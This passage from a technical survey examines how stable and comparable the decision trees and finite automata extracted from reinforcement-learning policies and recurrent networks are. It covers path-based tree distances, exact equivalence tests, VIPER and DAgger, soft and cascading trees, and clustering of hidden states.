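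The rule for unequal numbers of paths weights each path by adding up the ranges of the variables it restricts, so restricting one more variable can make a path heavier even though it now covers fewer inputs. A path limited to half the range of $x_1$ covers half of all inputs and weighs 0.5. If it is also limited to half the range of $x_2$, it covers a quarter of the inputs and weighs 1.0.

Bertsimas and Digalakis also state that their distance satisfies the triangle inequality, under which two trees can't be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third. However, their written proof covers only trees with equally many paths, and the inequality can fail for other trees. Take these three:

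- a tree that pushes right if $x_1 \leq 0.1$ and left otherwise
- a tree that pushes left if $x_1 \leq 0.9$ and right otherwise
- a single leaf that always pushes left

The distance from each one-split tree to the single leaf is 0.15, which is the sum of 0.05 for the matched left path and 0.1 for the unmatched right path. But the one-split trees are 1.0 from each other, because their right paths lie at opposite ends of the range. So two extracted trees can both be close to a reference tree but far from each other, and an experimenter should compare them directly.

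Published values of this distance are often given as percentages of a maximum, $2^D(2D + \lambda)$, which real trees rarely approach. Replacing the only variable in a one-split tree gives 12.5% of the maximum. When Bertsimas and Digalakis randomly changed every threshold in their trees by up to 100% of its value, the mean distance was also only 12.5%. So a small percentage does not show that two trees are similar. Calculating the distance also requires a range for each variable. CartPole's two velocities have no fixed limits, so the experimenter has to choose them, and wider limits make every difference in velocity look smaller.

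### The same tests in a different order

Some structural differences are only notation. An agent with four possible moves could have this tree:

```
x1 ≤ 0.5 ?
├─ yes: x2 ≤ 0.5 ?
│       ├─ yes: up
│       └─ no:  down
└─ no:  x2 ≤ 0.5 ?
        ├─ yes: left
        └─ no:  right
```

Another run could test the variables in the opposite order:

```
x2 ≤ 0.5 ?
├─ yes: x1 ≤ 0.5 ?
│       ├─ yes: up
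│       └─ no:  left
└─ no:  x1 ≤ 0.5 ?
        ├─ yes: down
        └─ no:  right
```

Both trees have the same four paths. For example, each goes down exactly when $x_1 \leq 0.5$ and $x_2 > 0.5$. The path distance is 0, and region stability and agreement are both 1. But the trees test different variables at all three positions, so a measure that compares variables position by position gives them the maximum distance. Sondag and colleagues use a similar pair to argue for comparing rules rather than node positions. The mammogram trees that tested shape and margin in opposite orders also differed in this way.

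Comparing trees as sets of paths ignores only some of the differences in how they are written. The two equivalent CartPole trees divide the state space along different lines, so their paths differ. If the pole's angle ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 and its angular velocity from −2 to 2, the path distance between the trees is 0.9, even though they choose the same action in every state.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, give an exact test for whether two trees compute the same function. It compares every path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different action. If an input can satisfy all the conditions on both paths, the trees disagree on that input. If no pair of paths has such an input, the trees compute the same function. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the trees.

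Each CartPole tree has two left paths and two right paths, so eight pairs of paths, one from each tree, lead to different actions. One pair would overlap only if an angle could be both at most 0.04 and greater than 0.04. None of the other pairs overlaps either, so the trees choose the same action on every input. Sampling could not prove that they always agree, since even 10,000 matching inputs are compatible with a disagreement rate of about 0.03%. When two such paths do overlap, the experimenter learns exactly where the trees disagree and can check whether the agent ever visits those states.

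McTavish and colleagues measured how common equivalent trees are among near-optimal ones. They used TreeFARMS, a program that lists a whole Rashomon set, to find every tree of depth at most 3 whose training objective was within 0.02 of the best. The objective was the error rate plus 0.01 per leaf. They then removed trees with a useless final split, where both leaves give the same prediction, and counted the distinct functions among the rest. The numbers are averages over five subsets of each data set:

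| Data set | All trees | Without useless final splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (acceptance of an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Counting the trees in the Rashomon set overstates the number of distinct functions by a factor of 5 to 12. Useless splits account for much of the excess, but 40 to 61% of the trees without them are still duplicates. An experimenter should therefore check for equivalence before counting different trees as evidence of instability. These percentages don't measure how often two runs of CART would produce different trees for the same function, because CART doesn't draw trees evenly from the Rashomon set.

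### Why trees have no unique smallest form

Two trees that compute the same function can still differ after each is reduced to its smallest equivalent. For example, take the function that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Any tree for it has to test both variables, so the tree that starts with $x_1$ and the tree that starts with $x_2$ are both as small as possible.

Comparing logical formulas has a similar problem, because a function can have more than one smallest formula. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a smallest formula made of alternatives, each a list of conditions, and compare the formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a function of four yes-or-no variables with two different smallest formulas, each with four alternatives of three conditions. If a program might return either one, the comparison could treat two equivalent trees as different.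 McTavish and colleagues avoid this by sorting the program's inputs and making its choices deterministic.

The Blake canonical form is unique for each function and lists every minimal set of conditions that guarantees a given output, but it can be far too long to use. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with $6r + 3$ nodes whose canonical form has at least $2^r$ alternatives, so the form for a tree with 123 nodes can have more than a million.

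With yes-or-no variables, the experimenter could also force a unique tree by fixing the order of the variables and removing every test that makes no difference. The variable at the root would then mostly reflect the chosen order.

### Minimising an automaton

A DFA has a unique smallest form. Minimisation finds it by deleting the states that no input can reach and grouping the rest by output. It then splits any group in which some input symbol takes two states to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state.

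The same procedure works for Moore machines. For the three-state CartPole machine, the first groups are {A} and {B, C}. B and C have identical successors, so their group never splits, and the minimised machine has two states.

Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, traces the uniqueness of the result to the Nerode relation. Let $L$ be a regular language, meaning a set of strings that some DFA accepts exactly. Two strings $w$ and $v$ are equivalent if no continuation $z$ separates them:

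$$w \equiv v \iff (\forall z:\ wz \in L \Leftrightarrow vz \in L).$$

In the language of strings that repeat "ab" any number of times, the empty string and "ab" are equivalent. The string "a" belongs to another class because only a continuation that starts with "b" can make it acceptable. The string "b" belongs to a third class because no continuation can make it acceptable.

If two strings lead a DFA for $L$ to the same state, every continuation has the same result for both, so they must be equivalent. A DFA for $L$ therefore needs at least one state per equivalence class. If it has exactly one per class, the state for $w$ must move to the state for $wa$ on the symbol $a$, and it must accept if and only if $w$ is in $L$. So any two minimal DFAs for $L$ can differ only in the names of their states.

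Two DFAs can therefore be compared exactly. The experimenter minimises both, matches their initial states, and follows each symbol from there. If the matching succeeds, the automata accept the same strings. To find a shortest string on which they differ, the experimenter can run both side by side, trying strings in order of length. The search must stop because there are finitely many pairs of states and it can skip any pair it has already reached.

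Suppose a second extraction returns the same three-state CartPole machine, except that an upright observation in state C leaves the machine in C instead of moving it to A. Both machines choose the same push after any single observation. After two upright observations, the original pushes left and the new one pushes right, so those two observations form a shortest string on which the machines differ. The new machine also keeps all three states after minimisation, because B and C now behave differently.

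### What uniqueness means for claims of instability

If two automata still differ in structure after minimisation, they behave differently on some string. If one run returns 12 states and another returns 9, but both reduce to the same five-state machine, the two runs extracted the same function. Decision trees may compute the same function even if they still differ in structure after every simplification, so the experimenter has to test separately whether the functions are equal.

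The guarantee for automata requires both models to read the same input symbols. When each run trains its own network to quantise observations, code 3 may mean something different in each run. The experimenter then has to feed both models the same raw observations or translate between the codes.

Missing transitions can also make the minimal machine non-unique. Suppose two states have the same action and differ only in where one observation leads. A third state is like them but has no transition for that observation, because it never occurred there during extraction. The third state could merge with either one, producing different machines of the same size. Sending every missing transition to a rejecting state makes the minimal DFA unique again, but it adds behaviour that was never observed during extraction.

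Exact equivalence can also be too strict for a policy, since it requires two machines to agree on every string, including some that the environment may never produce. For example, a left-leaning observation followed immediately by a right-leaning one would require the pole to cross the whole upright band in a single step. Two machines that differ only after such a sequence may control the cart identically.

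The number of states also does not measure how much two automata differ in behaviour. If the minimised two-state CartPole machine is changed to reverse its action after one particular sequence of ten observations at the start of an episode, its smallest form grows to 13 states, because it has to track progress through that sequence. The two machines still differ in only one action, after that one sequence. Comparing automata therefore requires measuring their agreement on realistic episodes as well as running the exact test.

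Even a careful count of tree structures can overstate or understate how many different functions the trees compute. In the count by Zhou, Xu and Hooker on the breast-tumour data, some trees with different structures may compute the same function. Their count also ignored thresholds and leaf predictions, so trees counted as having the same structure can compute different functions. The count does show that the choice of features was unstable.

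## Trees distilled from policies: sources of variation and experiments

Near-tied splits make trees vary from sample to sample even when every sample comes from the same distribution. The feedback loop in VIPER, the extraction procedure of Bastani and colleagues, adds to this variation because two runs can also produce different distributions of states.

### The steps of DAgger and VIPER

VIPER builds on DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It repeats five steps:

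1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round, the current policy is the teacher itself.
2. Label each recorded state with the teacher's action.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set at random from all the data so far, favouring states in which a wrong action is costly.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART and make it the current policy.

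After $N$ rounds, VIPER returns the tree that does best in cross-validation. DAgger skips step 4 and gives every state equal weight.

In step 4, the probability of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the future reward from state $s$ if the agent follows the teacher, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the future reward if it takes action $a$ and then follows the teacher. Suppose the pole is steady, and the agent will earn 100 more points after the correct push and 95 after the wrong one. This state has weight 5. If the pole is about to fall and the agent would earn only 2 more points after the wrong push, the weight is 98.

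When a teacher has no Q-function, only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability as $Q^*$. If $V^*$ is the value of the preferred action, a state where the teacher assigns 99% to one push and 1% to the other has weight $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. With a 55–45 split, the weight is only 0.2. So two teachers that always prefer the same action can produce different training sets if they assign that action different probabilities.

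VIPER's weighting makes its trees much smaller than DAgger's. On a version of the Atari game Pong with seven state variables, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the maximum score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Smaller trees have fewer tests that can change between runs, but a tree with 769 nodes still has 384 tests. Even if each test had a 99% chance of reappearing in a second run, given that the tests above it did, the whole tree would reappear only about 2% of the time. Bastani and colleagues do not compare the structure of trees from different runs.

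### Where chance enters a run

CartPole's random starting states are only one source of variation in the recorded data. In some other environments, the same action in the same state can have different results. The labels can also vary if the teacher samples its actions and the experimenter records the sampled actions instead of the most probable ones.

Resampling in step 4 adds more noise, and the uneven weights make it worse. Suppose the data contain 10,000 states, of which 500 have weight 98 and the rest have weight 5. If VIPER draws 10,000 samples, about half will come from the 500 critical states, so each of those will appear about ten times, and the copies add no information. If the scores of candidate tests vary equally in both groups, the resample estimates them about as precisely as 1,560 independent, equally weighted states would. For the near-tied CartPole tests with a gap of 0.005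 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this raises the probability that two samples disagree from 9% to 38%.

This calculation holds the gap fixed, but the weighting can also change it. If one variable predicts the teacher's action much better when the pole is about to fall, giving those states more weight will widen the gap between the tests and make the split more repeatable. The net effect depends on the task.

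The flip formula also assumes independent draws, but consecutive states are correlated because the pole barely moves between steps. Ten episodes of 500 steps therefore contain much less information than 5,000 independent states. Putting the raw number of states into the formula will overestimate how repeatable the tree is.

Chance also affects which of the $N$ trees VIPER returns. In Bastani and colleagues' CartPole task, where the policy had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward of 200. When a task is this easy, many of the trees may reach the maximum. Cross-validation then can't separate them, so the returned tree depends on the test episodes or on the order in which the program compares the trees.

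### How one tree shapes the next tree's data

After $N$ rounds, the accumulated data follow the distribution

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} n_i d_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} n_i},$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of states the teacher visits, $d_i$ is the distribution for the tree from round $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of states recorded under that policy. Only the first term is independent of the trees.

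Suppose two runs start with a small difference in one sample, and the teacher keeps the cart near the centre, so the first tree in each run does not need to test cart position. In run A, a slight imbalance in the tree's thresholds makes the cart drift right until it leaves the track, while in run B the cart drifts left. The two runs therefore collect data from opposite ends of the track. The teacher labels the new states in run A with pushes to the left, and the second tree may learn a test such as "cart position ≤ 1.2". The second tree in run B may learn "cart position ≤ −1.2" instead.

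Later rounds can correct this. If the second tree in run A fails on the left side of the track, its episodes will add labelled states from there to the training data, and both runs may end with a test for each side.

VIPER does less to correct harmless differences. A tree that balances the pole can keep disagreeing with the teacher in steady states, because those states have low weights in step 4 and errors there are penalized little. VIPER therefore pushes repeated runs harder to agree on critical actions than on the rest of the policy. This is sensible for control, but the tree contains tests for both kinds of state, and a reader can't tell from the tree which are which.

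Episode length also matters because the worst trees add the least data. A tree that drops the pole after 40 steps adds 400 states in ten episodes, while one that lasts 500 steps adds 5,000. However, many of the states from the worst trees are critical and get high weights.

More data would make the trees converge if the distribution stayed fixed. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) prove that, under mild assumptions, a tree extracted from enough generated data approaches the exact greedy tree, which a greedy learner would build without sampling error. The result doesn't apply across repeated runs of VIPER, because each run has its own distribution $\bar d$.

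The companion paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), proposes a direct measure of structural stability. For each pair of extracted trees, the measure is the fraction of corresponding nodes that test the same variable at the same threshold. It is strict, since tiny differences in threshold or a reordering of the tests would lower the score, so a high score would be strong evidence that the tests repeat.

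### Extraction from a fixed log

The simplest way to avoid the feedback is to record the teacher once and fit one tree to the log. The data then depend only on the teacher and the environment. To see how much the tree depends on the sample, the experimenter has to record a new log, or at least resample whole episodes from the old one.

A tree trained on a fixed log does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) repeats Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that if an imitator disagrees with the teacher on a share $\epsilon$ of the teacher's states, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the teacher's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 200$, an error rate of 0.1% and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound is 40. It grows with the square of the episode length because one early error can put the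 agent in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode.

Their experiment on Pong shows how large the loss can be. With trees capped at size 80, VIPER scored 21.0, while a version that always collected data from the teacher scored −7.6 despite equivalent fidelity. But Li and colleagues also object to VIPER's extra data, because some of the added states might never occur under the teacher, yet they affect the tree's structure. A reader could then mistake a test that compensates for the tree's imperfections for part of the teacher's strategy.

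Their method, Dpic, still learns from the log but changes how actions are scored. Ordinary imitation counts every wrong action as equally wrong. Dpic uses the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so the penalty depends on how much worse an action is than the teacher's. On Pong it performed about as well as VIPER, and its tree's distribution of states was closer to the teacher's, at a distance of 0.087 compared with 0.345. So at least in this case, the poor result from the log was partly due to the scoring.

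Scoring by cost can create exact ties, however. Suppose a node contains 90 states labelled "left" and 10 labelled "right", and a test splits them into one group with 50 "left" and 2 "right" and another with 40 "left" and 8 "right". Predicting "left" in both groups still gives 10 errors, so the score doesn't improve, although Gini impurity falls from 0.180 to 0.172. Every test that leaves "left" as the best prediction on both sides gets the same score, and Li and colleagues point out that the choice among them is arbitrary. They fix the problem with an entropy-based score, which removes a source of variation unrelated to the sample.

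In three simpler control tasks, Li and colleagues ran each method on ten different logs for each tree size. They could have measured how much the trees changed from log to log, but they reported only the average reward. On CartPole, for example, plain imitation with trees of at most 31 nodes averaged 190.0 out of 200, and the version of VIPER without added data averaged 168.6.

How an experimenter prepares the log is another source of variation. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues recorded a neural network for 1,500 episodes of MountainCar, then balanced the data to 55,695 states for each of the three actions. Balancing gives extra weight to states where the network takes a rare action, so the same log could give a different tree without it. The paper cites an older list of criteria for extracted rules that includes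 consistency, meaning stability when the network is retrained, but its own metrics (reward, fidelity, size and error in the estimated value of states) apply to one extracted model at a time.

Newer work also fits lists of rules to logs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes a method that records an agent's episodes and runs RIPPER, a standard rule learner, separately for each action. It also learns negative rules for actions the agent avoids. The method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) takes rules from stored experience and discards those whose conditions occur too rarely. Some states then match no rule, so the method picks their action by distance to the existing rules. If a condition is near the frequency cutoff, a small difference in counts between logs can remove its rule.

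*Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues) also extracts rules from samples. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues) uses oblique trees, which can test a combination of several variables at one node.

### The cascading-tree experiment

In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) directly compared trees from repeated runs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of CartPole and 10,000 of LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land safely, and trained five trees per setting on the same data. Hand-written heuristics generated the actions in both data sets, so there was no neural teacher.

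The trees were soft decision trees. Each node computes a probability of going left,

$$p_{\text{left}} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the state and the weights $w$ and bias $b$ are adjustable. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Because small changes in the weights change the output smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, starting from random weights. CART has no such starting point.

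Ding and colleagues also introduced cascading decision trees, which join two soft trees to avoid repeating the same calculation in many branches. The first tree computes a few intermediate features as weighted sums of the state variables, and the second uses those features to choose an action. A "2+2" tree has two levels in each part.

To compare two trees, Ding and colleagues matched each normalised weight vector with the nearest one in the other tree. With the indices in their formula made consistent, the distance is

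$$D(L,X) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_m \lVert l_m - x_n\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min_n \lVert l_m - x_n\rVert_1,$$

where $l_1,\dots,l_M$ and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the vectors on each side and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. They averaged $D$ over pairs of imitators, and also measured how far imitators were from random trees. For LunarLander, they could write the heuristic itself as a tree and measure the distance to that too.

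| Tree and depth | Task | Between imitators | To random trees | To the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft, 3 | CartPole | 0.21 | 0.90 | not measured |
| cascading, 1+2 | CartPole | 0.07 | 1.05 | not measured |
| cascading, 2+2 | CartPole | 0.19 | 1.03 | not measured |
| soft, 4 | LunarLander | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| cascading, 2+2 | LunarLander | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| cascading, 3+3 | LunarLander | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

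On CartPole, the distance between soft trees was less than a quarter of their distance from random trees. On LunarLander, it was more than half. The LunarLander imitators were also nearly as far from the heuristic as from random trees, and the 3+3 trees were slightly farther from it.

Some of the variation on LunarLander may be in the trees' behaviour. The depth-4 soft trees chose the heuristic's action 85.4% of the time, so two of them could disagree on up to 29% of inputs. The depth-3 CartPole trees were 94.5% accurate, so two of them could disagree on at most 11%. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the trees agreed with each other, so the actual disagreement could be much lower.

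Notation may account for another part of the variation. Flipping the sign of a node's weights and bias and swapping its two subtrees leaves the tree's output unchanged for every input, because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. A soft tree of depth 3 has seven such nodes, so it has $2^7 = 128$ equivalent versions. At depth 4 there are 32,768. Gradient descent can end at any of them, and $D$ treats $w$ and $-w$ as very different vectors unless another node is a closer match.

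The measure can also miss real differences. It leaves out each vector's position in the tree and, for soft trees, the actions at the leaves, so two soft trees with identical tests and opposite actions would have $D = 0$.

### From soft trees to readable ones

A soft tree with a weighted sum at every node is hard to read, so Ding and colleagues also discretised their trees. At each node, they kept only the variable with the largest weight and turned the bias into a threshold. They cite a known CartPole heuristic that shows how this can change a policy's actions. The rule pushes right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity, and left otherwise. A pole at angle 0.02 with angular velocity −0.3 gives −0.24, so the rule pushes left. If only the angle remains, the test becomes $\theta > 0$ and the rule pushes right.

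On CartPole, discretising the depth-3 soft trees reduced their accuracy from 94.5% to 50.0% and their reward from 500 to 42.5. With two equally common actions, 50.0% is no better than chance. The 2+2 cascading trees did much better. Their accuracy fell from 96.6% to 81.9%, and their reward was still 488.8. On LunarLander, discretising the 3+3 trees reduced their accuracy from 90.4% to 46.8% and their average reward from 173 to −210.

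Discretisation can also increase structural variation. If two weights are 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next, the soft nodes are almost the same but the discretised nodes test different variables. $D$ doesn't capture this difference when it is computed from the original weights.

### Feature importance in repeated runs

In the appendix, Ding and colleagues trained three soft trees of depth 5 on LunarLander in the same way to test whether they would assign importance to the same variables. The trees' test accuracies were 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8%, well above the 87.6% for this depth in the main experiment. If all three were tested on the same inputs, any two could disagree on at most about 6% of them.

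To keep differences in trajectories out of the comparison, Ding and colleagues evaluated all three trees on the states from one episode of the heuristic. They calculated the importance of each variable in three ways:

- the sum of the node weights along the path that the state takes
- the same sum, with each node weighted by the probability of the branch taken
- the gradient of the tree's output with respect to the variable

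The plots differed considerably between runs under all three methods. Trees of depth 3, 5 and 7 also differed from each other and from the heuristic.

The gradient result is the most informative because trees that compute the same function must have the same gradient, which depends only on how the output responds to the input. The sums of node weights can differ between such trees, because a node's weights can switch sign while its subtrees trade places. The three trees had different gradients, so they must have computed different functions, even though they nearly always chose the same action. For example, a tree that gives "fire the main engine" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 choose the same action, but their outputs can respond differently to a change in altitude. Ding and colleagues show these differences only in plots of a single episode, without a summary number, so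 their size is hard to judge.

### Are imitation trees unsuitable for explanation?

Ding and colleagues conclude that current methods of imitating an agent with tree-based models are not suitable for interpreting that agent. They cite the loss of accuracy after discretisation and the differences between runs. Their evidence justifies caution about soft trees, but it does not support their conclusion about tree-based models in general.

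All five runs in each setting of the experiment used the same 10,000 episodes, so the differences came from random starting weights and the random order of training. With the same data and a fixed tie-breaking rule, CART would have returned five identical trees, so the experiment doesn't measure how much CART trees change when the data changes. The loss from discretisation doesn't apply to VIPER either, because its CART trees test one variable at a time from the start.

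The results also differ a lot between settings. On CartPole, the 1+2 cascading trees were quite repeatable by the study's own measure, with a distance $D$ of 0.07 between imitators and 1.05 to random trees. They also had an accuracy of 95.4% and a perfect reward. Ding and colleagues prefer trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, but they report $D$ only for imitators, so the study doesn't establish that directly trained trees are more stable.

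The study used heuristics as teachers, so it provides limited evidence about neural teachers, whose decision boundaries may be less regular. But this also makes the LunarLander result more troubling because, unlike a neural network, the LunarLander heuristic had a tree form to recover. The imitators' weights were still about as far from the heuristic's as from those of random trees, and the imitators resembled each other more than they resembled the heuristic. An engineer who extracted five trees and trusted whatever they had in common could be mistaking the effects of the shared depth, training method and data for features of the policy.

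The imitators may still have predicted the source's actions correctly, since different tests can compute nearly the same function. But the distance shows that similar structure across runs does not establish how the source makes its decisions, so faithfulness has to be measured separately from repeatability.

A stable summary of the trees doesn't show that the trees themselves are stable either. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted CART trees that predict the responses of individual neurons from the state, and used the trees to rank network architectures by interpretability. They acknowledged that the trees may differ across configurations, so they varied the pruning strength and minimum leaf size on a pendulum task. One of their metrics measures how specifically each path in the trees corresponds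 to a single neuron. By this metric, the same architecture ranked first in four of the five configurations, but another ranked first when leaves had to contain at least 20% of the data. These rankings use averages over five seeds and could stay the same even if every tree changed, so the check supports the metric but leaves open whether the trees are stable.

Among the measures of structure in this line of work, the share of equal nodes dates from 2017 and the weight distance from 2020. To measure VIPER's stability, an experimenter would need to keep one trained network fixed, repeat the whole loop with new seeds, and compare the final trees by agreement and paths. Repeating only the last CART fit on the accumulated data would leave out the feedback between each tree and the data collected next.

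## Clustering hidden states into an automaton

The classical way to quantise a recurrent network's hidden states is to group similar vectors and treat each group as one state of the automaton. As *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) points out, this assumes that nearby hidden states behave alike. Most ways of dividing the vectors will give the same automaton if they form tight, well-separated groups, but otherwise the automaton depends on where the boundaries are drawn.

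### The four steps

Researchers developed the procedure in the 1990s for networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into a finite number of groups.
3. For each group and input symbol, count which groups the network moves to next, and keep only the most frequent one.
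4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

In step 1, a new sample of strings can miss a rare transition that the old sample contained. Marzouk describes breadth-first search as an alternative. It tries strings in order of length and stops extending a string when it reaches a group that an earlier string has reached. This avoids random sampling, but the first string to reach a group determines all of the group's transitions, even if extending later strings would have led to different groups.

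The oldest method for step 2 cuts the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a cut at 0.5 turns the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) into the code (1, 0, 0). The method uses no random seed, but the result depends heavily on the number of intervals. Ten hidden units give 1,024 possible codes with two intervals each and 59,049 with three. A fixed cut can also split a tight group, since activations of 0.49 and 0.51 get different codes. Marzouk tried this method on networks with 50 to 150 hidden units and found it slow and poor in performance.

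Most later work uses k-means. The experimenter chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm starts with $K$ centres, usually placed at random. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the random seed. Suppose the hidden vectors lie in four equally large clumps at (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and $K$ is 2. If the centres start in the clumps at (0, 0) and (0, 1), k-means groups the top two clumps together and the bottom two together. If they start at (0, 0) and (2, 0), it groups the left two and the right two, which gives much tighter clusters. When the centres start in two different clumps picked at random, a third of runs end with the looser top and bottom clusters. Running k-means several times and keeping the tightest result makes this less likely.

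Step 3 can also produce near-ties, like those between splits in a tree. Suppose 52% of moves from one cluster on the symbol 1 lead to cluster X and 48% lead to cluster Y. In a sample of 100 independent moves, more will lead to Y than to X about a third of the time. A changed transition can have wider effects than a changed test low in a tree, because the automaton continues from whichever state it has reached and may be wrong for the rest of the string.

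Minimisation removes some of this variation. If k-means splits one true state into three clusters with equivalent transitions, step 4 merges them again, and because the minimal DFA for a language is unique, the final automaton is the same as it would have been without the split. But a single wrong transition out of one of the three clusters can prevent the merger, so a few miscounted transitions can change the number of states in the final automaton.

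### What happens when K is too small

A small language shows how clustering can make a deterministic network look nondeterministic. It contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. Its minimal DFA has four states:

| State | Meaning | Next state on 1 | Next state on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the string does not end in 0 | none | one |
| one | it ends in one 0 | none | two |
| two | it ends in two 0s | none | failed |
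| failed | it has contained 000 | failed | failed |

Suppose a network has learned this language perfectly and the experimenter sets $K = 3$. At least two of the four states must then share a cluster. If k-means puts "one" and "two" together, a 0 sometimes keeps the network inside the merged cluster (from "one" to "two") and sometimes takes it out (from "two" to "failed"). The same hidden vector and symbol always lead to the same next vector, but the table of counts shows one cluster with two destinations for the same symbol. Wang and colleagues warn that this falsely suggests that the network is nondeterministic.

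In long random strings, about two thirds of the 0s read in the merged cluster lead back into it. Step 3 keeps that transition and discards the one to "failed", so the extracted automaton can never reach "failed". After minimisation, it has one state and accepts every string. A larger sample would not help, because the network can reach "failed" only through "two", so there are always at least as many moves from "one" to "two" as from "two" to "failed". Repeated extractions with this clustering would therefore all produce the same wrong automaton.

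A different seed might instead merge "two" and "failed" into one cluster. In long random strings, most vectors in that cluster belong to "failed", so if the experimenter labels clusters by majority, the extracted automaton rejects every string that contains 00. The two seeds would give automata that disagree on nearly all long strings, although the network and the sample were the same.

Setting $K$ to the true number of states is usually not enough either. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages. Because they knew the minimal automaton for each language, they could label every hidden vector with the automaton state that the same string reaches. They called a clustering perfect if no cluster mixed vectors from different states. With $n$ as the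 number of states in the minimal automaton, k-means gave these results:

| Number of clusters | Perfect clusterings | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 49 | 4% |
| $2n$ | 209 | 15% |
| $4n$ | 432 | 32% |
| $6n$ | 629 | 47% |
| $8n$ | 783 | 58% |

A network built by hand helps explain why extra clusters are needed. Muškardin and colleagues describe how to set a simple recurrent network's weights so that it simulates a given automaton. The hidden vector encodes the latest transition (the previous state and the symbol), so an automaton with four states and two symbols produces eight clusters. Trained networks also seem to use more clusters than the minimal automaton has states. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues built from perfect clusterings were larger than necessary but minimised to the correct one.

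The choice of clustering method also matters. Mean shift, which looks for peaks in the density of the vectors, got a perfect score on 84 networks at its default bandwidth and on 1,331 at an eighth of it. But the narrower bandwidth sometimes produced more than 1,400 clusters for about 2,500 vectors. A cluster of one or two vectors can hardly mix states, so a perfect score is then weak evidence about the network.

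Raising $K$ also leaves fewer observations for each transition. With two symbols and 10,000 recorded moves, each pair of cluster and symbol has 250 moves on average at $K = 20$, but only 25 at $K = 200$. For very small languages, a comfortable range of intermediate values works. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* used $K = 20$ for languages that need at most seven states, and found by manual inspection that the exact value made little difference.

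### Kolen's two objections

Choosing a larger $K$ helps only if some finite division of the hidden states is correct. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that there may be none. He started from the definition used in automaton minimisation, which treats two states as the same only if every future input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Clustering instead treats two states as the same if their vectors are close together.

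His first objection is that nearby vectors can move apart exponentially fast. One of his examples is the rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$, which outputs A when $x$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Here are the values and outputs from two starting points that differ by 0.001:

| Output number | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300, A | 0.301, A |
| 2 | 0.840, B | 0.842, B |
| 3 | 0.538, B | 0.533, B |
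| 4 | 0.994, B | 0.996, B |
| 5 | 0.022, A | 0.018, A |
| 6 | 0.088, A | 0.069, A |
| 7 | 0.321, A | 0.258, A |
| 8 | 0.872, B | 0.765, B |
| 9 | 0.448, A | 0.719, B |

The first eight outputs are identical and the ninth differs, so 0.300 and 0.301 are different states by Kolen's definition. A finer division only postpones the problem, because the gap between two nearby points doubles at each step on average until it is about as wide as the whole range. Two points that start a thousand times closer together will typically separate only about ten steps later.

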